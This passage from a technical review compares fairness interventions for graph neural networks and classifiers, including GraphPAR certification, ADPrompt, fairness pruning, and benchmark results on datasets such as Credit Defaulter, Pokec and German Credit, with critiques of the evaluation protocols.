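GraphPAR can prove for an individual node that the prediction won't change anywhere on the line. The proof uses smoothing, which means adding random noise to an input many times and summarising the results. For the adapter, the summary is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. An existing theorem then gives a distance d_cs, the furthest this centre can move when the input moves by up to ε times the length of α. For the classifier, the summary is the most common label. A second theorem says that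 this label can't change as long as the input moves by less than

d_rs = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on how often the most common label is predicted, p_B is an upper limit on how often any other label is, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 1, d_rs is 1.28 for a 90% to 10% split and 0.25 for a 60% to 40% split. The prediction is provably stable when d_cs is smaller than d_rs. If an adapter's output can move by 0.5, the prediction is therefore provably stable for a node with the first split but not for a node with the second.

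The table shows the results for one pre-trained model, DGI. The last column gives the share of test nodes whose predictions are provably stable, measured on the smoothed versions.

| Graph | Version | Accuracy | Parity gap | Provably stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Defaulter | no debiasing | 75.7% | 7.9 | 27.6% |
| | RandAT | 76.9% | 5.9 | 37.1% |
| | MinMax | 74.4% | 3.8 | 89.6% |
| Pokec-z | no debiasing | 67.9% | 4.7 | 1.5% |
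| | RandAT | 67.1% | 1.9 | 11.0% |
| | MinMax | 68.3% | 1.6 | 94.5% |
| Pokec-n | no debiasing | 68.6% | 3.6 | 0.7% |
| | RandAT | 68.9% | 1.2 | 0.5% |
| | MinMax | 68.4% | 1.7 | 78.0% |

On Pokec-n, RandAT had the smallest parity gap but almost no provably stable nodes, so the two measures capture different things. A person's prediction is stable if it would stay the same after a shift towards the other group's average. Even when predictions are stable, the groups can have different rates of positive predictions, because they may differ in ways that α doesn't capture, such as how spread out they are.

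The size of ε also matters, because moving a person from one group's average to the other's takes t = 1. MinMax achieved its best fairness on Pokec-z with ε = 0.5, which covers only half that distance. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed models, which on Credit Defaulter were 1.7 to 3.6 points less accurate than the ordinary MinMax models. MinMax still does better than FairVGNN on that dataset. Judging by accuracy and F1, it appears to have identified slightly more defaulters than the version without debiasing, so its smaller gap didn't come from accepting more people.

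#### Correcting features and messages

Yang, Fu and Li's ADPrompt also leaves the pre-trained GNN unchanged but corrects its input and the information that passes through it. It borrows the idea of prompting from language models, where a developer changes the input instead of the model.

ADPrompt makes two kinds of correction. A small network reads each node's features and produces a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and ADPrompt multiplies the feature by that number. Unlike the weights in EDITS, these numbers can differ from person to person. A second small network reads the representations of two connected nodes and produces a list of numbers, which ADPrompt adds to the message between them in every layer. All nodes share the two networks, so people without labels get corrections too. ADPrompt trains both networks to predict the labels while making it hard for an adversary to guess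 each person's group. It does not add or remove edges.

Yang and colleagues present the layer-by-layer limit from the start of this section as a fairness guarantee, but it is much weaker than GraphPAR's. They assert without derivation that the message corrections reduce γ and r, although the frozen weights that determine γ don't change. They also argue correctly that the corrected features contain no more information about the group than the originals, but this doesn't imply their conclusion that the groups' averages must be closer.

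The experiments used four graphs, four ways of pre-training a two-layer GCN, and a 50-shot setting, which normally means 50 labelled nodes per class. Compared with training only a classifier on the frozen model, ADPrompt narrowed the parity gap in all 16 combinations and raised accuracy in 13. With InfoMax pre-training, the gap on German Credit fell from 7.3 points to 1.3 and accuracy rose from 58.5% to 64.3%. On Pokec-z, the gap fell from 6.1 points to 0.7 while accuracy stayed at about 70%. With BGRL pre-training, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 66.1% on Pokec-z, where the gap without ADPrompt was only 1.1 points.

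ADPrompt had the smallest gap of the eight methods, or tied for it, in 14 of the 16 combinations, but often by only a few hundredths of a point, and the results are averages of three runs with no measure of spread. On the credit graphs, every method was also less accurate than approving everyone, which would be right about 70% of the time on German Credit and 78% on Credit Defaulter if the test sets have the same mix of labels as the full data. ADPrompt never exceeded 66% on these graphs. Training on equal numbers of both labels could explain this, since it pushes a model to predict the rarer label more often. AUC would settle whether it does, but the main results don't include it.

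### Pruning, editing and initialising weights

A more direct approach is to find the parameters responsible for the gap and remove them. Most work on this concerns networks without message passing. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) compares how strongly each neuron in a language model responds to pairs of prompts that differ only in a demographic word, such as "old" or "young" neighbour, and sets the neurons with the largest differences to zero. Switching off 1 to 40 neurons left the models with 97% to 101% of their original scores on capability benchmarks. *NeuFair* (2024) searches for a group of neurons whose removal improves fairness the most and lowers F1 the least, without retraining the network. It considers the neurons together because the effect of one can depend on the others.

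Pruning a network only to make it smaller can increase disparities between groups. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) reports that Hansen and Søgaard found slightly larger group disparities in language tasks when they removed a large share of a network's weights. The same survey reports that Tang and colleagues found reasonably accurate and fair subnetworks by selecting which of a network's random starting weights to keep, without training them. *Towards Fairness-aware Adversarial Network Pruning* (2023) also finds such subnetworks, by choosing weights so that an adversary fails to recognise the group.

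Setting neurons to zero is harder to apply to a GNN than to an ordinary network, because it removes a neuron's signal from every message a node sends as well as from the node's own representation. A neuron that reveals group membership in a segregated part of the graph may therefore be useful in a mixed part.

The choice of starting weights could matter for graphs too. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) proves that a GNN's resistance to small malicious changes in its input depends on its initial weights and the number of training epochs. NIFTY treats a flipped protected attribute as one such small change, so a good initialisation might also improve fairness, but the 2025 paper's experiments measured only robustness.

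### Which of these count as pre-processing

None of the four graph methods is pre-processing in the usual sense. FairVGNN and NIFTY are in-processing methods because they change the weights while the GNN learns the task. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) also classifies NIFTY as in-processing. FairVGNN's masks depend on the labels, the adversary and the GNN as it trains, even though they resemble feature selection.

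GraphPAR and ADPrompt are harder to classify because the main model is already trained when they start. Both still use the task's labels and train together with the classifier, so they act during adaptation. ADPrompt resembles pre-processing because it edits features, but its edits suit one frozen GNN and one task, so there is no reason to expect the same result with a different model. Classifications also differ between papers. Zhang and colleagues call EDITS pre-processing and NIFTY in-processing, but they list FairGNN, which trains a GNN against an adversary, as post-processing.

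A change to a pre-trained model counts as pre-processing if the publisher makes it before anyone trains the model for a particular task. *Fairness Pruning* could count if a developer fine-tuned the pruned language model afterwards, but it would be post-processing if they used the model as it is. Finding fair subnetworks in untrained networks doesn't count, even though no weight changes, because the search for which weights to keep is how the network learns the task.

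## How the methods compare in experiments

Most results so far come from the inventors of the method being tested, who chose the data, the settings and the competing methods. Several studies have instead run many methods under one protocol. Pre-processing usually looks weaker in these studies, though their rankings also depend on the protocol.

### Fairness of the data and fairness of the model

Oldfield and colleagues built FairPrep, a benchmarking toolkit based on AIF360. It measures a dataset's fairness before and after cleaning, then trains a model on each version. The table gives the results before training. The ratio is the disadvantaged group's base rate divided by the favoured group's, and the gap is the difference between the two rates in percentage points.

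| Dataset | Measure | Original | Reweighing | Optimised pre-processing | Learned representations | Disparate impact remover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | positive labels | 23.9% | 23.9% | 25.2% | 9.5% | 23.9% |
| | ratio | 0.360 | 1.000 | 0.816 | 0.601 | 0.360 |
| | gap | 19.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 19.5 |
| COMPAS | positive labels | 53.0% | 53.0% | 52.9% | 3.1% | 53.0% |
| | ratio | 0.788 | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
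| | gap | 13.5 | 0 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 13.5 |
| German Credit | positive labels | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.4% | 100% | 70.0% |
| | ratio | 0.897 | 1.000 | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.897 |
| | gap | 7.5 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 7.5 |

Reweighing's weights guarantee its perfect scores, so those scores don't show how a trained model behaves. Oldfield and colleagues conclude from the remover's unchanged scores that it has limited impact on its own, but measures based on labels can't detect repairs to features.

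On COMPAS, learned representations left only 161 of the 2,795 positive labels. The gap between the two groups' positive rates almost disappeared, but the ratio of the rates stayed about the same because both groups lost positive labels in nearly the same proportion. On German Credit, everyone got a positive label, which gives a perfect score on both measures but leaves a model nothing to learn. Calmon and colleagues found that learned representations are sensitive to their settings, so a different setting might have kept more of the original labels.

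The only published results after training are for reweighing, with logistic regression on Census Income. Oldfield and colleagues varied the cut-off for a positive prediction from 0.01 to 0.99. On the original data, the fairness measures changed a lot with the cut-off, so a method can look better or worse by chance when tested at a single cut-off. With reweighing, the ratio and the gap stayed closer to equality across the range, and balanced accuracy was about the same. Even so, one group can have extra missed cases that don't show up in overall accuracy, as Ionescu and colleagues found in their simulations.

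The order in the table can reverse once a model is trained on the data. In Celis and colleagues' tests on Census Income, the decision trees' predictions had a ratio of 0.85 with reweighing and 0.97 with optimised pre-processing, so reweighing's perfect score on the data did not carry over to the model. The two studies set up the methods separately, which may explain part of the difference between these results and the table.

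### Simulated loans

*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* compares pre-processing with in-processing on artificial loan applications. Members of group A start with more wealth than members of group B and are more likely to have a job, a car and a house. In most scenarios a prejudiced lender also raises A's credit scores by 40% to 60% and lowers B's by the same percentage. The 16 scenarios combine four levels of prejudice with four group sizes.

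The in-processing methods train a series of models, each correcting the previous one's violations of a fairness constraint, and combine them. With a demographic parity constraint, they ranked first for fairness in all 16 scenarios when the classifier trained on the whole dataset at once. Reweighing never ranked first. With a constraint on error rates, they ranked first for predictive performance in 14 scenarios, and reweighing was never in the top two.

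The study also tested fixed weights of 1.5 for everyone in group B and 0.5 for everyone in group A. These weights never ranked in the top two for fairness. This fits the earlier formula for logistic regression, in which the odds shift by the ratio of a group's weight for positive records to its weight for negative ones. Here that ratio is 1 in both groups, so the formula predicts no shift.

When the data arrived in small batches, the demographic parity constraint ranked first for fairness in 15 of 16 scenarios, and reweighing never ranked in the top two. However, this comparison also mixes two kinds of model, because reweighing used a decision tree that updates with each new record, while the constraint needed a classifier made of many boosted trees. The performance figures need careful interpretation in both settings because the labels include the lender's prejudice.

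### Choosing cut-offs after training

Cruz and Hardt (2023, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*) tested whether any of the more elaborate methods beats post-processing with a separate cut-off for each group. They argue that earlier comparisons were flawed in two ways. Some compared methods built on different models, so a better model could be mistaken for a better fairness method. Others required post-processing to equalise the groups' error rates exactly but let competing methods leave some difference, which reduces accuracy less.

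Unprocessing makes it possible to compare models that differ in both accuracy and fairness. It takes a finished model, whatever method produced it, and sets each group's cut-off to maximise accuracy regardless of fairness. Suppose one model is 80% accurate with a 5-point difference between the groups' error rates, and another is 82% accurate with a 15-point difference. Neither is clearly better. If unprocessing raises the first model's accuracy only to 81%, the second model probably has more informative scores. Adjusting the second model's cut-offs until the difference is 5 points should give at least 80% accuracy.

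Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from US census surveys, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows each and race as the protected attribute. For each task they trained 1,000 models, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learner and fairness method. They picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its cut-offs to allow different amounts of unfairness. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate.

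The adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level of unfairness. The two pre-processing methods, learned fair representations and a method that removes the correlation between the features and the group, had the weakest trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Learned representations could bring the error rates close together, but only with a large loss of accuracy. One of the in-processing methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model, while adjusting the cut-offs took little time.

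The result has a theoretical basis. Hardt, Price and Srebro proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, adjusting its cut-offs is close to the best way to equalise error rates. Modern methods for tabular data, such as boosted trees, probably produce such scores on datasets of this size. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

They did not test reweighing or optimised pre-processing either. For a logistic regression that takes group as an input, though, reweighing amounts to using a separate cut-off for each group, so choosing the cut-offs directly should do at least as well. Choosing them directly also lets the developer try several levels of fairness without retraining.

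The main argument for pre-processing here is legal, because reweighing and relabelling can produce a model that never uses a person's group when making decisions.

### Editing features, edges or both

Merchant and Castillo ran eight interventions on four graphs with three GNNs: a GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN, which sums neighbours' representations instead of averaging them. Besides their full method, PFR-AX, they tested versions that edit only the edges or only the features. The table gives AUC and the demographic parity gap in points for the GCN, averaged over five runs.

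| Graph | Unchanged | Edges only | Features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 68.7%, 5.2 | 64.3%, 2.1 | 69.8%, 4.2 | 63.8%, 3.9 |
| Credit Defaulter | 72.0%, 2.5 | 72.1%, 3.1 | 73.5%, 0.3 | 72.7%, 1.3 |
| Penn94 | 76.1%, 1.9 | 69.0%, 1.9 | 79.6%, 1.2 | 73.4%, 1.4 |
| Pokec-z | 70.1%, 0.5 | 66.0%, 0.2 | 61.6%, 0.2 | 61.5%, 0.5 |

Editing only the features narrowed the gap on all four graphs and raised AUC on three. Editing only the edges lowered AUC by 4 to 7 points on three graphs, probably because the rebuilt network lost connections that helped prediction.

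Editing only the features left the smallest gap in six of the 12 combinations of graph and GNN. Editing only the edges did so in three, and editing both did so in the other three, by at most 0.1 points. Editing both therefore seems to offer little benefit over editing only the features.

Deleting the protected attribute narrowed the gap in nine of the 12 combinations, usually with little change in AUC. EDITS ran on three of the graphs and narrowed the gap in six of nine combinations, the same number as deletion did on those graphs. But for the GCN on Credit Defaulter, deletion widened the gap from 2.5 to 6.2 points and lowered AUC from 72.0% to 68.1%.

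Merchant and Castillo also propose a post-processing rule, which changes some randomly chosen negative predictions in the protected group to positive. For GraphSAGE on Credit Defaulter, the stronger version cut the gap from 4.5 points to 0.2, and AUC fell from 73.7% to 72.5%. On Penn94 the rule widened the gap for all three GNNs. The rule can only raise the protected group's share of positive predictions, so it helps only if that share starts out too low. It also treats equally qualified people differently, because it picks them at random.

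The ranking also depends on the fairness measure. With the GCN on German Credit, all eight interventions narrowed the demographic parity gap but widened the equal opportunity gap, from 1.3 points to between 1.5 and 3.7.

German Credit is also too small to separate the methods. Only about 62 of the 200 test clients are in the smaller group. If a model approved 70% of clients at random, the standard error of the gap would be

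√[0.7 × 0.3 × (1/62 + 1/138)] ≈ 0.07

and chance alone would produce a gap of about 5.6 points on average. The plain GCN's gap was 5.2, so a difference of a point or two between methods may reflect luck or a higher approval rate.

### Pre-processing against fair GNNs

Cong and colleagues compared FairSample, their own method, with three methods they class as pre-processing: EDITS, FairAdj and FCGE, which trains node embeddings that an adversary can't use to guess people's groups. EDITS and FairAdj ran out of memory on every graph except a network of 403 NBA players. On that network, EDITS had 60.0% accuracy and a 17.4-point gap, both worse than a GAT with no fairness method (71.4% and 11.9 points). FairSample had 67.8% accuracy and a 6.2-point gap.

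With so few players, the gaps varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was 10.0 points for EDITS and 6.9 for FairSample, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.156). FCGE ran on all six datasets and had a larger gap than FairSample on each.

Cong and colleagues attribute the weak results to these methods preparing the graph or the embeddings without using the task's labels. The rule for choosing settings may also have contributed. For each method, they considered only settings with a validation accuracy of at least 95% of the best result by any method, then chose the one with the smallest gap. If a method had no such setting, they used its most accurate one, whatever its gap. If EDITS was as inaccurate in validation as in testing, it was therefore not tuned for fairness.

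EDITS did better in Dong and colleagues' 2024 benchmark of ten fair graph methods on seven graphs. Each cell gives the AUC and the parity gap in points for a GCN.

| Graph | Plain | EDITS | FairGNN | NIFTY | FairVGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 67.4%, 32.4 | 60.0%, 0.2 | 52.9%, 14.2 | 62.9%, 0.3 | 65.5%, 3.1 |
| Credit Defaulter | 62.6%, 20.6 | 61.1%, 10.7 | 56.7%, 2.5 | 61.9%, 12.5 | 68.8%, 9.9 |
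| Recidivism | 84.6%, 8.5 | 92.3%, 7.4 | 92.9%, 7.5 | 85.6%, 7.9 | 84.7%, 6.5 |

A different method had the smallest gap on each of these graphs. EDITS ran out of memory on the other four. It was also among the slowest on Credit Defaulter, because it optimises the whole graph.

Across the benchmark, FairWalk and CrossWalk, which ignore node features, had the best average ranks for the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps. But FairGNN and another GNN method did much better on a third measure, the largest difference in predictive performance between groups. No method did well on all three. Similarly, each of the three methods for individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar predictions, did best on the measure it was designed for.

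The most recent comparison is in *FairProp* (October 2026), where Kariotakis and Konar tested their own method against 18 others on three tasks. The table gives AUC and the dyadic parity gap in points for link prediction on three networks of scientific papers. APPNP is the ordinary GNN that FairProp modifies.

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 90.8%, 3.1 | 88.5%, 1.4 | 95.7%, 8.1 |
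| EDITS | 90.5%, 0.9 | 87.9%, 0.8 | 96.6%, 2.8 |
| FairDrop | 92.2%, 2.2 | 90.0%, 1.5 | 96.7%, 6.0 |
| FairAdj | 91.5%, 1.9 | 88.8%, 1.3 | 96.9%, 5.0 |
| FairProp | 89.7%, 0.3 | 87.5%, 0.2 | 94.2%, 0.3 |

FairProp nearly closed the gap on all three and lost 1 to 1.5 points of AUC compared with APPNP. EDITS kept slightly more AUC and had a smaller gap than FairDrop or FairAdj, its best result in any of these studies. EDITS did much worse at predicting a number for each node. On Pokec-n it cut the gap between the groups' average predictions from 0.152 to 0.020, but the average error almost tripled, from 0.199 to 0.586. FairProp removed the gap there without increasing the error.

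In node classification, FairProp's fairness gaps ranged from 0.2 to 3.5 points, compared with 3.5 to 18.4 for APPNP, and its accuracy was at most 0.4 points lower. However, APPNP was only 67.1% accurate on Recidivism, where ordinary models in other studies reach 84% to 88%, and a small loss is easier to achieve from such a low baseline.

Kariotakis and Konar also ran the other methods with their inventors' published settings where available. These settings may not suit a different data split, and many of the methods were not designed for link prediction or numerical outcomes.

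### What the benchmark graphs can show

In Credit Defaulter, German Credit and Recidivism, the edges join people with similar records. Merchant and Castillo, for example, add an edge when the similarity between two people's features exceeds 0.8 on German Credit or 0.7 on Credit Defaulter. Since the edges come from the features, they add little that a model couldn't learn from the features alone. These three are the only graphs in Dong and colleagues' benchmark on which every method could run.

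Graphs with the same name can also differ greatly because studies may choose different similarity thresholds. Credit Defaulter has about 200,000 edges in Dong and colleagues' benchmark and 1.4 million in Merchant and Castillo's tests.

*Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) counts how often edges join people of each group and label. The table compares shares derived from those counts with the shares random edges would produce.

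| Graph | Edges within a group | Expected by chance | Edges within a label | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 80% | 57% | 59% | 58% |
| Credit Defaulter | 96% | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Recidivism | 52% | 50% | 78% | 53% |

German Credit is close to a worst case for a GNN. Its edges connect people of the same sex more often than random edges would, but they connect people with the same credit risk no more often. Averaging over neighbours therefore strengthens the information about sex and adds almost none about risk.

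Qian and colleagues then compared GNNs with an ordinary neural network that does not use the edges. They tuned every method under the same rule and averaged the results over five runs. Each cell shows accuracy and the parity gap in points.

| Graph | No edges | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 71.4%, 7.3 | 71.5%, 36.7 | 69.8%, 1.8 | 70.4%, 4.8 |
| Credit Defaulter | 76.9%, 2.3 | 73.6%, 11.5 | 73.4%, 4.4 | 73.5%, 8.6 |
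| Recidivism | 88.1%, 0.8 | 84.5%, 7.4 | 84.5%, 7.3 | 77.7%, 5.0 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2%, 2.8 | 69.4%, 4.8 | 66.0%, 2.4 | 64.5%, 3.5 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4%, 6.6 | 70.2%, 7.8 | 65.7%, 5.8 | 65.6%, 5.7 |
| NBA | 67.3%, 4.0 | 72.0%, 2.0 | 70.3%, 1.9 | 62.4%, 6.2 |

On the three similarity graphs, ignoring the edges was the most effective edit. On Recidivism, it gave a gap of 0.8 points and higher accuracy than the GCN, whereas EDITS left gaps of 5.4 points in the paper that introduced it and 7.4 points in the 2024 benchmark. On Credit Defaulter, the network without edges also had higher accuracy and a smaller gap than both fair GNNs.

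Qian and colleagues' figures don't support their stronger claims that the edge-free network beats the fair GNNs on every measure and that all six graphs lack useful structure. Both fair GNNs had smaller gaps than the edge-free network on German Credit. On the three real social networks, the GCN was 3 to 5 points more accurate than the edge-free network, so those edges help prediction. But the GCN's gaps there were close to those of the edge-free network, which leaves fairness methods little to improve.

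They therefore built seven new datasets in which edges improve predictions but increase the gap. Two are fully artificial. On the first, which has 5,000 nodes, the GCN had an accuracy of 87.0% and a gap of 11.0 points, compared with 78.8% and 1.8 points without edges. FairGNN kept most of the accuracy (85.1%) and cut the gap to 1.8 points, while NIFTY widened it to 15.8 points.

A new version of German Credit has 4,000 fewer edges between people with different labels and 2,500 more between people with the same label. On this version the order reversed, and the gap was 4.3 points for NIFTY and 18.9 for FairGNN. The edge changes appear to use everyone's labels, including those in the test set. If so, the GCN's accuracy of 82.1% is partly due to test labels leaking through the edges.

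In a dataset of athletes on Twitter, the task is to predict whether someone plays basketball or baseball, and race is the protected attribute. The positive label applies to 92% of the athletes in one racial group and 7% in the other, so even a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 86 points between the groups' positive prediction rates. Closing that gap would lower accuracy by more than 42 points according to Kamiran and Calders' formula, and there is no obvious reason to want equal rates in this task. The GCN's gap of 81.1 points mostly reflects how well it identifies the sport.

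Qian and colleagues tested only FairGNN and NIFTY, which both act during training. Their new datasets would be good for testing EDITS and PFR-AX, because the benefit of repairing edges can only be measured on graphs whose edges affect the predictions.

### Which version of the model to report

A GNN changes with every pass through the training data, so researchers have to choose which version to test. Qian and colleagues trained a GCN with NIFTY on German Credit and applied three rules from earlier papers for making that choice.

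| Rule for choosing the version | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| smallest gaps among versions above set accuracy and AUC thresholds | 69.2% | 62.0% | 2.6 |
| lowest validation loss | 69.2% | 64.8% | 8.2 |
| highest validation AUC | 61.6% | 64.3% | 5.6 |

The gap varies threefold even when the method stays the same, and this variation is larger than the difference between many of the methods compared above. The paper that introduced NIFTY used the validation-loss rule for NIFTY and the AUC rule for FairGNN, so its comparison of the two partly reflects the different rules. Dong and colleagues chose settings by validation loss, which does not measure fairness.

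Qian and colleagues propose the same selection rule for every method. Among the versions whose accuracy, AUC and F1 score on the validation set are all close to their best values, it picks the one with the smallest sum of the two gaps. The published procedure lowers the threshold in steps from 95% to 90% of the best values, but it never stops early, so it gives the same result as using 90% from the start.

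Including F1 rules out models that have no fairness gaps only because they predict the negative class for everyone. When Qian and colleagues used AUC to choose a version of FairGNN for the NBA network, the chosen model predicted a low salary for every player. Both fairness gaps were therefore exactly zero, but accuracy was 47.9% and F1 was zero.
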